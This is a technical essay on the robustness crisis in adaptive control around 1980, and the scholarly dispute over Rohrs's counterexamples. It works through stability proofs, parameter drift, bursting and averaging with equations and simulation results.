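# The robustness crisis in adaptive control and its lessons for controllers that learn online

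## What is an adaptive controller, and why was it thought safe by 1980?

An adaptive controller is a feedback controller that changes its own settings while it runs. An engineer picks an ordinary controller's settings once, from a model of the machine, but an adaptive controller has an additional rule, the adaptive law, that keeps revising them from measured signals. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) describes the purpose as reaching or keeping a desired level of performance when the dynamics of the process are unknown or change with time. The book's applications include a galvanising line and a phosphate-drying furnace.

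Adaptive control went through a crisis around 1980. After almost two decades of trying, theorists had just proved that several adaptive controllers were stable from any starting condition. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) soon argued, in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, that the same controllers would become unstable in practice because of small disturbances and fast dynamics that the proofs had left out. The crisis is relevant again because engineers now build controllers from neural networks, some of which keep learning after deployment.

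### Feedback, gain and lag

The plant is the physical system under control, such as an aircraft, a motor or a furnace. A sensor measures the plant's output, the controller computes an input from the measurement, and the plant responds, which changes the next measurement. The plant and controller together form a closed loop. The controller's gain is how strongly it reacts. For example, a heating controller with a gain of 3 kilowatts per degree adds 6 kilowatts when a room is 2 degrees too cold.

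A high-gain controller reacts strongly to errors, so it removes them quickly and requires little knowledge of the plant, but lag limits how high the gain can be. When the input to a linear plant is a sine wave, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, larger or smaller and usually later. The ratio of the output's size to the input's is the plant's gain at that frequency, and the delay, as a fraction of a 360-degree cycle, is the phase shift. A transfer function is the formula that gives both for every frequency.

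Feedback reverses the sign of a wave travelling around the loop, so that the correction opposes the error. But at a frequency where the plant delays the wave by 180 degrees, or half a cycle, the error has itself reversed by the time the correction arrives, so the correction reinforces it. The wave then shrinks with each trip if the gain around the whole loop is below one at that frequency, but grows if the gain is above one, making the loop unstable. How much gain a loop can have and remain stable therefore depends on its lag, and every physical plant has some lag at high frequencies.

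Ioannou and Kokotovic (1982), in *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign*, give an example with very little algebra in it. The simple version of their plant is

x' = ax + u

where x is the output, x' its rate of change, u the input and a a positive constant. With no input, x grows exponentially. With the control u = −Kx the equation becomes x' = (a − K)x, and x decays for every K greater than a. No gain is too high. They then add a fast lag with time constant μ, which hardly alters the plant's slow behaviour, and the loop is now stable only when K lies between a and 1/μ − a. For a = 4 and μ = 0.05 that means between 4 and 16. A designer working from the simple model would have no inkling of the upper limit. Control engineers call such omitted behaviour unmodeled dynamics.

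### Fixed controllers and adaptive ones

If a designer knows that a lies between 1 and 4, a fixed gain of 6 works for the whole range. This is the approach of robust control. *Nonlinear and Adaptive Control* (Liberzon, 2013) distinguishes robust from adaptive control by the size of the uncertainty. Robust control usually deals with a small, bounded range, whereas an adaptive controller should work even when a could be any real number. No fixed gain K works for every real a, so an adaptive controller has to vary K.

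There are two main ways to adapt a controller. In model reference adaptive control (MRAC), the engineer specifies a reference model that responds to commands the way the plant should. The model and the plant receive the same command, and the adaptive law adjusts the controller to shrink the difference between their outputs. This is usually direct adaptation, because the law changes the controller's own parameters. A self-tuning regulator is usually indirect. It estimates the plant's constants from the data, often by recursive least squares (curve fitting that updates with each new measurement), and then computes a controller from the estimates.

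The survey *Adaptive Systems* (2014) shows how small the difference between the direct and indirect methods can be. For a plant x' = ax + bu, the ideal feedback gain is a fraction that combines a, b and a constant of the reference model. The direct method adjusts the whole fraction as one unknown, while the indirect method estimates a and b separately and then calculates the fraction. In both methods, the controller uses its current estimates as if they were correct, which is called certainty equivalence.

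### The MIT rule

The first push came from flight control. Jet aircraft of the 1950s covered a far wider range of speeds and altitudes than their predecessors, and autopilots with constant gains performed well in only a small part of it. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues at MIT proposed an outer loop that would tune the autopilot in flight. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, give their adaptive law, which became known as the MIT rule:

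θ' = −k e (∂e/∂θ)

Here θ is the adjustable parameter, e is the difference between the actual and the reference output, and k is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast θ changes. The derivative ∂e/∂θ is the rate at which e changes with θ. The rule therefore adjusts θ in the direction that reduces the squared error. This is gradient descent, the method now used to train neural networks.

The MIT rule often worked, but sometimes the loop went unstable, and for a long time nobody could predict when. Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory* puts the "unpredictable failure of the MIT rule" first among the field's embarrassments. Annaswamy and Fradkov connect the instability with phase lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter; a fuller explanation, in terms of time scales, came later. Gradient descent reduces the error if the rest of the system stays constant, but here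 the parameter is part of a dynamic feedback loop, and each adjustment changes the signals from which the law computes the next one. According to *Adaptive Systems*, immature theory and poor hardware together cast serious doubt on the whole approach, especially after the crash of the X-15 research aircraft, and researchers turned to studying stability.

In the 1960s several researchers, most famously Parks in 1966, proposed avoiding this problem by starting from a stability proof instead of the gradient and choosing the adaptive law that made the proof work. The proof relied on a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that is positive everywhere except at the desired resting point and never increases as the system runs. If such a function exists, the system cannot become unstable.

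### A proof in six steps

The plant x' = ax + u is enough to show the method. The constant a is unknown and may have any value. The controller is

u = −Kx, with K' = γx²

where γ, the adaptation gain, is any positive number. While x is away from zero K rises, and it stops rising when x reaches zero. Liberzon's notes treat the same controller in slightly different notation, and the proof runs as follows.

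1. Choose any constant M greater than a. The designer need not know M, since it appears only in the proof. Define V = x²/2 + (K − M)²/(2γ). This is zero when x = 0 and K = M, and positive everywhere else.

2. Differentiate V. The first term contributes x·x' = (a − K)x². The second contributes (K − M)K'/γ = (K − M)x². In the sum, K cancels: V' = −(M − a)x². Since M exceeds a, V' is never positive.

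3. So V never exceeds its starting value. A large x or a large K would make V large, and hence both stay bounded for all time.

4. Integrate V' from the start onwards. V cannot fall below zero, so (M − a) times the total area under x² is at most V(0). That area is finite.

5. A finite area does not by itself force x to zero, because x² could consist of endless pulses that keep their height and get narrower and narrower. Such pulses would need steeper and steeper sides. But x' = (a − K)x, and step 3 has bounded both x and K, so the slope is bounded too. Therefore x goes to zero. (The general form of this step is Barbalat's lemma.)

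6. K never decreases and it is bounded, so it settles at some constant.

The key step is the cancellation in step 2. The adaptive law has exactly the form needed to remove the one term whose sign is unknown, so the unknown a no longer causes difficulty. Step 5 is easier to get wrong than it looks. Liberzon mentions a famous paper by Monopoli that used this kind of argument without first establishing that the signals were bounded, and people spent years trying to find out whether its claim was true anyway.

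What has the proof delivered? Bounded signals and an output that goes to zero, for every a, every starting point and every positive γ. It has not delivered a correct value of K. In this example one can even work out where K ends up. Put M = a in step 2 and V' becomes zero, so the quantity γx² + (K − a)² never changes. When x has died away, K must therefore equal

a + √((K(0) − a)² + γx(0)²)

for any start with x(0) different from zero. Take a = 4, γ = 5 and K(0) = 3. If x starts at 1, K settles at about 6.4. If x starts at 2.4, it settles at about 9.5. The plant is the same in both runs, and the final gain mostly records how large the initial upset was. Anyone who read K as a measurement of the plant would be mistaken.

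A bounded state can still grow large. With a = 4, K(0) = 0, x(0) = 1 and a slow γ of 0.01, the same formula implies that x climbs to about 40 before it comes back down. Raising γ to 100 lowers the peak to about 1.08, but K then finishes near 14.8 instead of 8. In this model the higher γ doesn't reduce stability, so fast adaptation looks like an improvement with no drawback. It would look less safe if the plant included the fast lag from the earlier example, which limits K to 16.

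A controller can also make the plant follow a command well with the wrong parameters. In a simulation in *Adaptive Systems*, a first-order plant tracked its reference model with little or no error while the controller's parameters quickly converged to the wrong values. Ioannou and Kokotovic state that K approaches its ideal value from any starting point if the command signal has enough variety.

### The theorems of 1978 to 1980

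The scalar example is easy because the controller measures the plant's entire state. An aircraft or a chemical reactor has many internal variables, and sensors measure only some of them. The controller must work with filtered records of past inputs and outputs, and it is much harder to prove that all those signals stay bounded while the parameters change. Ioannou and Kokotovic write that global stability was an open problem for almost two decades.

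Between 1978 and 1980 several groups solved the stability problem. Rohrs and colleagues list their algorithms, including continuous-time ones by Narendra and Valavani, by Feuer and Morse, by Narendra, Lin and Valavani, and by Morse, and a digital counterpart by Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines. The results had much the same form. For any linear plant with constant but unknown parameters that meets certain assumptions, every signal in the loop stays bounded and the tracking error goes to zero, whatever the initial conditions. Other work from the same years showed that algorithms with quite different origins were closely related. The earlier MIT rule had failed without warning, so it was reasonable to think that the field's main problem had now been solved.

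The assumptions were as follows.

The designer knows the plant's relative degree. A transfer function is a ratio of two polynomials. Its poles are the roots of the denominator, and its zeros are the roots of the numerator. The relative degree is the number of poles minus the number of zeros, which is also the number of times one must differentiate the output before the input appears directly. It is one for x' = ax + u. In a stable plant with stable zeros, each unit of relative degree adds 90 degrees of lag at very high frequencies, so overlooking a single actuator with a first-order lag makes the designer's number wrong.

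The proofs assume that the designer knows an upper bound on the plant's order, which is the number of its poles. The controller for a plant of order n has about 2n adjustable parameters, enough that some setting of them makes the plant match the reference model exactly. In the proofs, the parameter error is the difference between the current parameters and this ideal setting. If the real plant has more poles than the bound allows, the ideal setting may not exist. Rohrs and colleagues thought this problem was fatal in practice, because every physical system has further dynamics at high enough frequencies.

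The proofs required the error transfer function to be strictly positive real. This was the least intuitive of their conditions and the one they relied on most. In MRAC, a wrong parameter produces a disturbance inside the loop, which passes through this transfer function and comes out as tracking error. The adaptive law multiplies the error by a measured signal to determine which way to move the parameter. If both are sine waves and the error lags the signal by an angle φ, the average of their product is proportional to the cosine of φ. The parameter therefore moves the right way on average if the lag is below 90 degrees, but the wrong way if the lag exceeds 90 degrees and the cosine becomes negative.

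A strictly positive real transfer function is essentially a stable one whose phase shift stays under 90 degrees at every frequency. A single first-order lag qualifies, which is why the scalar example gave no trouble, but two in series do not. For plants of higher relative degree, theorists had the controller compute a correction and add it to the measured error so that the combined error satisfied the condition. The designer needs to know the relative degree to build that correction, so, as Rohrs and colleagues point out, the first assumption and this one are the same. They add that models of physical systems are least accurate in this respect, the phase at high frequency.

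Annaswamy and Fradkov add two conditions to the list. The sign of the plant's gain must be known, because if the input in the scalar example acted as −u, a rising K would drive x away from zero faster and faster. The plant's zeros must also be stable, because the controller cancels them, and cancelling an unstable zero leaves a growing signal hidden inside the loop.

Finally, the proof assumes that there is no disturbance. With an unknown disturbance d, the scalar plant becomes x' = ax + u + d, and step 2 of the proof gives V' = −(M − a)x² + xd. When x is small, the second term can outweigh the first, so V may rise, and every later step of the proof then fails. A fixed linear controller has no comparable weakness, since a bounded disturbance moves its output around but cannot make a stable loop unstable. Specialists had some warning of this before the crisis. In 1979 Egardt, whose algorithms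 were among those with stability proofs, had shown that small disturbances could destabilise adaptive control laws.

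## What did the Rohrs counterexample show?

Egardt had warned only about disturbances. Charles Rohrs, a doctoral student at MIT, simulated several of the algorithms that had recently been proved stable, subjecting them to both disturbances and fast dynamics that the design model left out. The loop repeatedly went unstable. He published the work with his supervisors, Michael Athans and Lena Valavani, and with Gunter Stein, first at a conference in 1982 and then in a journal in 1985. Valavani had co-written two of the stability proofs that the work called into question.

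The Rohrs counterexample showed that an adaptive loop with a stability proof can fail under small violations of the proof's assumptions, even though an ordinary feedback loop usually tolerates such violations. It contradicts no theorem, because every one of Rohrs's simulations breaks at least one assumption of the proofs.

### Multiply, integrate, multiply

Rohrs and colleagues trace the problem to the adaptive law. Let w be a signal the controller measures, k the adjustable parameter that multiplies it, and e the tracking error. The law changes k at a rate proportional to −we, and the controller applies kw to the plant. The error is therefore multiplied by w, integrated over time, and multiplied by w again before it reaches the plant's input.

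Suppose both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency ω:

w = b + c sin ωt

e = a sin(ωt + φ)

Leave out the minus sign and set the adaptation gain to one. The three operations then give the following.

1. The product we has an average of ½ac cos φ, which is nonzero unless the two waves are exactly 90 degrees apart. The rest of the product oscillates around zero.

2. Integration turns that average into ½ac cos φ · t, which grows in a straight line. The oscillating terms stay bounded.

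3. The second multiplication by w produces, among other terms, ½ac² cos φ · t sin ωt. This is a sine wave at the original frequency whose size increases for as long as the error lasts.

To prove this, Rohrs and colleagues compare the total squared error over a run of length T with the total squared output of the three operations. The error total grows in proportion to T, and the output total grows in proportion to T³. The gain is the square root of the ratio of output to error, so it grows in proportion to T and has no finite bound.

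Infinite gain is less serious than it sounds. A plain integrator has it, since a constant input makes its output grow forever, and many ordinary industrial controllers contain an integrator. The stability proofs relied on passivity rather than gain. Passivity means roughly that the multiply-integrate-multiply path cannot supply more energy than it has taken in. A feedback loop made of a passive part and a strictly positive real part is stable however large the gain. So without disturbances, the infinite gain does no harm until the phase lag in the rest of the loop exceeds 90 degrees, but unmodeled dynamics push the lag past that limit.

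### Phase reversal and parameter drift

There are two ways for the growing term to destabilise the loop, and they call for different remedies.

Phase reversal requires a sine wave, from either the command or a disturbance, at the frequency where the rest of the loop delays it by 180 degrees. The correction then reinforces the error. In the adaptive loop, the gain at that frequency keeps increasing instead of staying constant as it would in a fixed loop. The oscillation therefore grows steadily at first, then explosively once the gain around the whole loop exceeds one.

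Parameter drift can happen at any frequency, including zero. It appears in step 2 above, where the parameter k has a part that grows in proportion to time. If an error persists that adaptation cannot remove, k keeps moving in one direction. A disturbance in the measured output always causes such an error, because the same measurement enters both w and e and so correlates them. The output may look settled while k drifts, but the system becomes unstable once the feedback gain exceeds the highest value that the plant's lag allows.

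In his 1982 thesis, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs attributes the drift to this correlation, not to the unmodeled dynamics, which only make the consequences worse. Even with a perfect model, a feedback gain that rises without bound must eventually destabilise any plant of relative degree three or more, because such a plant is stable only up to a certain gain.

### The plant

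The simulated plant has the transfer function

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

where s is the variable of the polynomials. The designer knows only the first factor, which corresponds to y' = −y + 2u, a lag with a time constant of one second. The second factor is the unmodeled part. It behaves like two more lags in series, each of about a fifteenth of a second, and it has almost no effect on slow signals.

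The reference model is 3/(s + 3), so the engineer wants the loop to respond three times as fast as the plant alone. The controller is u = k_r r + k_y y, where r is the command, and the adaptive law adjusts k_r and k_y with an adaptation gain of one. All the runs start from k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14. Here K stands for −k_y, so it is a feedback gain in the same sense as before and starts at 0.65. If the simple model were true, K = 1 and k_r = 1.5 would make the loop match the reference model exactly.

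How large a fixed K can the real plant tolerate? With K held constant, the poles of the closed loop are the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + (229 + 458K)

By the Routh test, a cubic of this form with positive coefficients has only stable roots when the product of its two middle coefficients exceeds the constant term. Here the product is 31 × 259 = 8,029, so K must stay below about 17.0. At that limit the loop oscillates at √259, or about 16.1 radians per second (2.6 cycles per second), which is also the frequency at which the plant's lag reaches 180 degrees.

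A controller frozen at K = 0.65 would therefore have an enormous margin.

### The runs

The journal version of the paper by Rohrs and colleagues contains six main runs. The first five use the plant above. The sixth replaces the plant's fast part with a poorly damped one, 100/(s² + 8s + 100), which tends to ring.

| Reference input | Disturbance | Length plotted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | 20 s | unstable |
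| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | 20 s | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 s | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 s | unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | 1,120 s | unstable after a long calm |
| 2 (poorly damped plant) | 0.1 sin 8t | 560 s | unstable |

The run with a command at 16.1 radians per second shows phase reversal. The oscillation and the parameters grew linearly, and then the output diverged while the parameters were still well inside the region where a linearised analysis predicted stability. Checking only whether the current gains were acceptable would have given no warning. Rohrs chose the rather large amplitude of 1.85 because a smaller one would have delayed the failure beyond a simulation of reasonable length.

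The command at 8 radians per second did no damage because the adaptive law could match the reference model with stable gains. Making the real plant reproduce the model's response to a single sine wave of frequency ω requires K = 1.2 + 0.061ω². For ω = 8 this is about 5.1, well within the stable range. For ω = 16.1 it is 17.0, exactly at the edge of stability. The calculation ignores the small constant in the command, but it explains why frequency matters so much.

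A loop that looks stable for 20 seconds can still fail later. In the thesis, Rohrs gave the same 8-radian command to another of the algorithms, which had an additional filter, and the output seemed to be converging. But the feedback parameter kept drifting, and when he ran the simulation longer, the loop suddenly became unstable. Even a constant command could cause instability if it was large enough, because the law multiplies the error by measured signals, so large signals speed up adaptation. For the simplest algorithm, the threshold was about 4.2.

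The run with a constant disturbance is the easiest to check by hand. The command is zero, so the reference output is zero too, and the measured output serves as both w and e. The law becomes K' = y², where y now includes the disturbance. This is the law from the six-step proof, and under it K can never come down. Feedback reduces the constant disturbance of 3 to 3/(1 + 2K) in the measured output, so

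K' = 9/(1 + 2K)²

as long as K changes slowly. Integrating this from K = 0.65, one finds that K reaches 17 after about 800 seconds. The drift slows down as it proceeds, since a higher gain suppresses the disturbance better, but it doesn't stop. The simulated failure falls within the 1,120 seconds of the plot, which fits, because an oscillation needs some time to grow after K has crossed the limit. The job here was merely to hold an output at zero. Rohrs and colleagues conclude that the algorithm has "no ability to act even as a regulator" when such disturbances are present.

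The poorly damped plant fails for the same reason, but at a lower gain. The Routh test puts its stability limit at K = 4.4 instead of 17.0. The disturbance in that run was a fifth as large and the drift was slower, yet the loop went unstable in roughly the same time.

### How small a disturbance, and how long?

Rohrs and colleagues state that the drift ends in instability however small the disturbance, and that the time this takes is inversely proportional to the square of the part of the disturbance that remains in the output. Both statements follow from the equation for K'. With a constant disturbance of 0.3 instead of 3, the system would take a hundred times as long to become unstable, about 22 hours.

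The same scaling exposes an error in the original publication. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, reported that a constant disturbance of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and sine waves of similar size had each destabilised this same plant, and remarked on how small these disturbances were. But a disturbance a million times smaller takes a million million times as long to destabilise the plant, which for this run is some 25 million years. Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic pointed out errors in the simulations, and in April 1983 Rohrs and colleagues thanked them and issued corrected runs with disturbances of ordinary size. These runs still went unstable, so the correction did not overturn the mechanism. It did remove the 1982 paper's most frightening suggestion, that practically immeasurable noise could destabilise an adaptive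 loop within a short run.

A disturbance of 0.5 against a command of 2 is large but not unrealistic, and it destabilized the loop in less than ten minutes.

### Filters and slow sampling

Rohrs argued in his thesis that the obvious fix, filtering out high frequencies before they reach the adaptive law, cannot work. To the controller, a low-pass filter on the plant's output is part of the plant and adds lag. A filter on the error adds lag to the adaptation path, so the phase lag reaches the dangerous 180 degrees at a lower frequency. The filter therefore increases the phase lag around the loop, which determines what counts as a high frequency.

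Slower sampling prevented some of the instability. A digital controller measures and acts at intervals, and Rohrs compared intervals of 0.04 and 0.4 seconds. At the longer interval, the fast dynamics have practically finished between samples, so the sampled plant looks almost exactly like the simple model. A sinusoidal command at the 180-degree frequency no longer caused instability, and the parameters converged. However, sinusoidal disturbances still produced drift and eventual instability.

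This experiment separates the two mechanisms more clearly than any run in the table. Phase reversal under a command depends on unmodeled dynamics, and a designer can avoid it by sampling slowly. Often that isn't possible, because, as Rohrs notes, good tracking may require sampling up to 20 times as fast as the loop's bandwidth. The drift remains even when the model is practically right.

### The dispute

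Rohrs had presented versions of this work at conferences since 1980, and the conclusion changed as people there argued vigorously over it. In 1982, Rohrs and colleagues wrote that instability would set in "with a high probability", and that the existing algorithms could not be considered serious practical alternatives to other control methods unless someone fixed how they reacted to disturbances. In the 1985 journal version, they wrote that the same problems "can cause" instability, where earlier they had written "will cause". They also accepted adaptive control where engineers can guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable, and asked how the adaptive systems already in use differ from the theoretical ones.

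The retreat was justified. The infinite gain is a theorem, but Rohrs and colleagues call the step from there to instability heuristic, and it relies on the simulations for support. The thesis states that there is no proof that instability will occur in the situations it describes, and no guarantee that it won't occur in others. Rohrs and colleagues also didn't survey real plants and their disturbances, so they had no basis for a statement about probability.

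Directly after the paper, the journal printed a commentary by Karl Johan Åström, a co-inventor of the self-tuning regulator. Åström accepts the simulations but disputes the explanation. He thinks infinite gain is only part of the explanation, and that the main fault is that a constant command carries too little information. It can determine only one parameter, but the controller adjusts two. The two may therefore settle anywhere along a curve, and disturbances push them along it until the gains are too high for the unmodeled dynamics. He proposes persistent excitation at suitably low frequencies, or switching adaptation off when the signals are uninformative, and sums this up as the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

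For Rohrs's plant with a constant command, the curve of zero steady-state error is the line k_r = K + 0.5. The starting values, k_r = 1.14 and K = 0.65, lie almost exactly on this line, which continues past K = 17. Åström (1983), in *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control*, supported the argument with averaged equations for the slow movement of the parameters. Riedle, Cyr and Kokotovic (1984), in *Disturbance instabilities in an adaptive system*, also derived a drift equation and showed that occasional but persistent switches in a constant disturbance can drive the equilibrium to infinity.

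Åström's explanation is better because it predicts where the parameters will go, whereas infinite gain implies only that nothing bounds them. It is less convincing as a defence of the algorithms, because many control loops exist to hold a constant set point and engineers cannot choose the disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues concede in the journal version that excitation can help, but they warn that it may allow only extremely small disturbances or modelling errors, and that it must be strong at low frequencies to outweigh the destabilising signals.

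Looking back in 2005, Anderson raised two further objections. The first was that the conditions in the stability proofs were sufficient but not necessary, so breaking them does not imply instability. This is correct. In Rohrs's own run at 8 radians per second, the lag at the starting gains was 133 degrees, far more than a strictly positive real transfer function allows, yet no instability appeared. The objection refutes any claim that adaptive loops must fail when there are unmodeled dynamics, but it does not undermine the evidence from the five runs that did fail.

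Anderson's other objection is that adaptive controllers were already working in practice. This counts against the 1982 conclusion, but how much depends on which controllers they were. In *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control*, Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985) gave an explanation both sides could accept, which was that many of the successful applications sampled slowly enough to avoid the frequencies where the model is wrong. Åström's commentary mentions that several practical systems also monitored excitation, and added perturbations or stopped adapting when it was poor. Engineers were therefore not running the bare algorithms of the theorems, so their success is little evidence of whether those algorithms are safe.

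Rohrs was too pessimistic about repairs. Egardt had suggested stopping adaptation while the error is small, or pulling the parameters back when they grow too large. Rohrs called these "fairly unsatisfactory alternatives" in his thesis and said they might not work with unmodeled dynamics. Modifications of this kind became the standard answer, and theorists later proved that one of them, projection, keeps the plant in his counterexample stable. But none of the replies removes the drift in the unmodified laws published between 1978 and 1980 when the command is constant and a disturbance persists.

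## Why do adaptive loops drift, burst or blow up?

Rohrs's simulations showed that adaptive loops can fail, but different runs failed for different reasons. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (Ioannou and Kokotovic, 1984) distinguished five kinds of failure: parameter drift, "linear" instability, "fast adaptation" instability, "high frequency" instability and "throughput" instability. Four of the five occur in a plant with only two variables, taken from the pair's 1982 report, and much of their behavior can be worked out by hand. The list does not include bursting, in which a steady loop becomes erratic for a short time and then recovers, and which needs a different example.

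### A plant with a stability window

The plant is

y' = ay + 2z − u

μz' = −z + u

where y is the output, u the input, and z an internal variable, perhaps an actuator, that follows u with a time constant μ. If μ is tiny, z equals u and the first line becomes y' = ay + u, the simple plant of the six-step proof. The fast part doesn't change the size of a sine wave passing through it. It only makes the wave late, by roughly 2μ for slow signals, or a tenth of a second when μ = 0.05.

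Now close the loop with a fixed gain, u = −Ky. Eliminating z leaves one equation for the output:

y'' + (1/μ − a − K) y' + ((K − a)/μ) y = 0

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The motion dies out when both coefficients are positive, which requires K > a for the spring and K < 1/μ − a for the friction. These are the two limits quoted earlier. For a = 4 and μ = 0.05, the friction is 16 − K and the spring stiffness is 20(K − 4). Raising K both stiffens the spring and reduces the friction, so the loop's oscillations last longer as K approaches 16. A slower actuator narrows the range of stable K, and at μ = 0.125 no value of K is stable.

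"Linear" instability occurs when K is outside the window, where the loop would be unstable even if K stopped changing. Since the adaptive law K' = γy² never lowers K, a gain that has passed the upper limit cannot return to the window, as Ioannou and Kokotovic pointed out in 1982.

"Throughput" instability requires a different plant, in which the input reaches the sensor directly through the fast dynamics. Suppose the sensor reads y − cz, with c a small positive constant. The second equation then becomes μz' = −(1 − cK)z − Ky, and for a fast actuator z grows without bound once K exceeds about 1/c. Making the actuator even faster does not raise that limit. The 1982 report excluded such plants because even a constant gain can destabilise them.

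### Too far, too late, too fast

Ioannou and Kokotovic simulated the adaptive loop with a = 4, K(0) = 3 and the actuator output starting slightly above its input (z − u = 1). The controller had to bring y to zero, with no disturbance and no command.

| y(0) | μ | γ | Window for a fixed K | Final K if there were no lag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5 | 4 to 16 | 6.4 | y goes to zero |
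| 2.4 | 0.05 | 5 | 4 to 16 | 9.5 | y grows without bound |
| 1 | 0.07 | 5 | 4 to 10.3 | 6.4 | y grows without bound |
| 1 | 0.05 | 30 | 4 to 16 | 9.6 | y grows without bound |

The fifth column gives the final value of the gain K predicted by the simple model's formula. Every value lies inside the window, so a designer who knew the window exactly and trusted these predictions would have approved all four runs.

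In the second run, K rises too far before the input can bring y down. Numerical integration shows K passing 9.5 after about 0.16 seconds, when y is still about 3, above its starting value. The input that should reduce y is still working its way through the actuator. K keeps rising and is close to 13 by the time y first crosses zero. By then the friction term has fallen from 13 to about 3, so y overshoots and swings back. Since the law squares y, a swing in either direction raises K further and removes more friction, until none is left.

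The last run is a case of "fast adaptation" instability. It differs from the successful run only in its higher adaptation gain γ, which was purely an improvement in the simple model. With the actuator included, K can move as quickly as the dynamics the designer left out, so it can no longer be treated as a parameter distinct from the ordinary signals. In the 1982 analysis, instability becomes a danger when γ is comparable with 1/μ, which is 20 here.

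Ioannou and Kokotovic also proved that if this plant has no disturbance and μ is small enough, there is a region of starting points from which y still goes exactly to zero and K settles. The region shrinks as γ increases and expands to cover every starting point as μ goes to zero. So the fast dynamics turn a global guarantee into a regional one, which is a much smaller loss than Rohrs's early papers suggested.

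### Drift from a constant offset

Suppose the loop has started well and K has settled at 7, comfortably inside the window. The sensor has a small constant offset d, so the controller receives y + d. The following example is calculated from the equations and is not one of the runs that Ioannou and Kokotovic reported.

1. While K changes slowly, the plant stays near its resting point, where z = u and ay − K(y + d) = 0.

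2. Solving this gives a measured output of y + d = −ad/(K − a). It is never zero, because the plant needs a nonzero input to hold it at a nonzero y.

3. The adaptive law squares the measured output: K' = γa²d²/(K − a)².

4. Integrating, the time from K = 7 to K = 16 is (12³ − 3³)/(3γa²d²).

With a = 4, γ = 5 and d = 0.1, K reaches 16 after about 709 seconds. With d = 0.2 it takes about 177 seconds, the same inverse-square scaling as in Rohrs's runs. Halving γ doubles the time, but reducing either γ or the disturbance only delays the failure.

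A test that ends before then will show the loop improving. As K climbs from 7 to 16 with d = 0.1, the measured output shrinks from 0.13 to 0.03, and the real output's distance from zero falls from 0.23 to 0.13. The only sign of danger is the loss of friction, which can't be seen unless something jolts the loop hard enough to make it ring. A constant load of size ad on the plant's input produces the same drift as the sensor offset.

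Drift in this loop ends in a blow-up because K cannot decrease. A loop can recover only if its adaptive law can move the parameters back.

### Bursting

A first-order plant with two unknown parameters is enough to explain bursting. Hovd and Bitmead, in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, use the sampled plant

y(next) = −a·y + b·u

with a = b = 0.7, and estimate both numbers from noisy measurements while the input stays constant. A constant input reveals only the steady ratio of output to input, b/(1 + a), here 0.41. As in Åström's account of the Rohrs runs, the estimates can therefore settle anywhere along a line, in this case b = 0.41(1 + a). The simulated estimates start far off, at a = 2 and b = 6, move quickly to the line, and then wander along it with the noise.

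Their example has no controller, so let us add one. Write â and b̂ for the estimates, and let the controller choose the input that would bring y to the set point in a single step if the estimates were right: u = (r + ây)/b̂, where r is the set point. When the estimates lie on the line, the real plant multiplies any deviation from the set point, at each step, by

(â − a)/(1 + â)

With correct estimates this factor is zero. At â = 0 it is −0.7, so deviations alternate in sign and die away. When â falls below −0.15, where b̂ is 0.35, the factor drops below −1 and every deviation grows. Even then, the plant would stay at the set point if nothing disturbed it, and the estimated model still predicts the steady output exactly.

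In the burst that follows, the output swings above and below the set point by increasing amounts, and the input swings with it. These varied signals contain the information that the constant ones lacked, so the estimator moves â and b̂ back towards the true values. The loop calms down, the signals become constant again, and the drift restarts. Hovd and Bitmead describe the extreme version, in which the estimates approach a model that no input can control. That model is the point â = −1, b̂ = 0 on the line above. As b̂ approaches zero, a controller that divides by it calls for enormous inputs.

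Brian Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) is the standard reference on bursting. According to Espana and Praly (1993), Anderson attributes bursting under random disturbances to reference signals that are not persistently exciting, meaning that they lack the continuing variety needed to identify every parameter. Even round-off error in a computer simulation can be enough of a disturbance to cause bursting, according to Mareels's *Dynamics of Adaptive Control* (1986).

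An estimator that can track a changing plant can also drift. Ordinary recursive least squares gives all past data equal weight, so new measurements have less and less effect, and the estimator eventually almost stops adapting. It then cannot drift much, but it also cannot follow changes in the plant. Engineers therefore make it discount old data, which also keeps it sensitive to new noise, so it can still drift after a year of service.

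Drift need not lead to a burst soon, or at all. Hovd and Bitmead ran a second example for two million samples, with five unknown parameters and a reference signal that was sufficient to identify only four. The estimates drifted visibly, but the tracking looked much the same as in a run where the drift had been stopped. The risk of a burst depends on whether the line of equally good estimates leads to values that make the loop unstable, and on how long noise takes to push the estimates that far.

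### Freezing the parameter

The drift calculation treated K as constant while y settled and only then let K move, which is the basic idea of averaging. Riedle (1986), in *Integral Manifolds of Slow Adaptation*, describes the method in two stages. The first holds the parameters fixed and finds the steady response of all the other signals. The second puts that response into the adaptive law and averages the result over time, which leaves an equation for the parameters alone. The method requires the parameters to move much more slowly than the other signals in the loop. It also requires the loop to be stable at each fixed setting of the parameters, since otherwise there is no steady response to average.

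Averaging finally made sense of the MIT rule. Mareels studies its simplest form, in which a single adjustable gain θ sits in front of a stable plant, outside any feedback loop except the one that adaptation creates:

θ' = −γ(y − yₘ)yₘ

Here yₘ is the output of the reference model. Even this small system turned out to have three separate ways of going unstable.

When the command is a constant R, and the plant and the model each consist of two one-second lags in series, the loop is unstable whenever γR² exceeds 2, where γ is the adaptation gain. This happens even though there is no modelling error. Doubling the command has the same effect on stability as quadrupling the adaptation gain. An autopilot could therefore pass its trials with small commands and go unstable under larger ones, which helps to explain why the rule's failures seemed so unpredictable.

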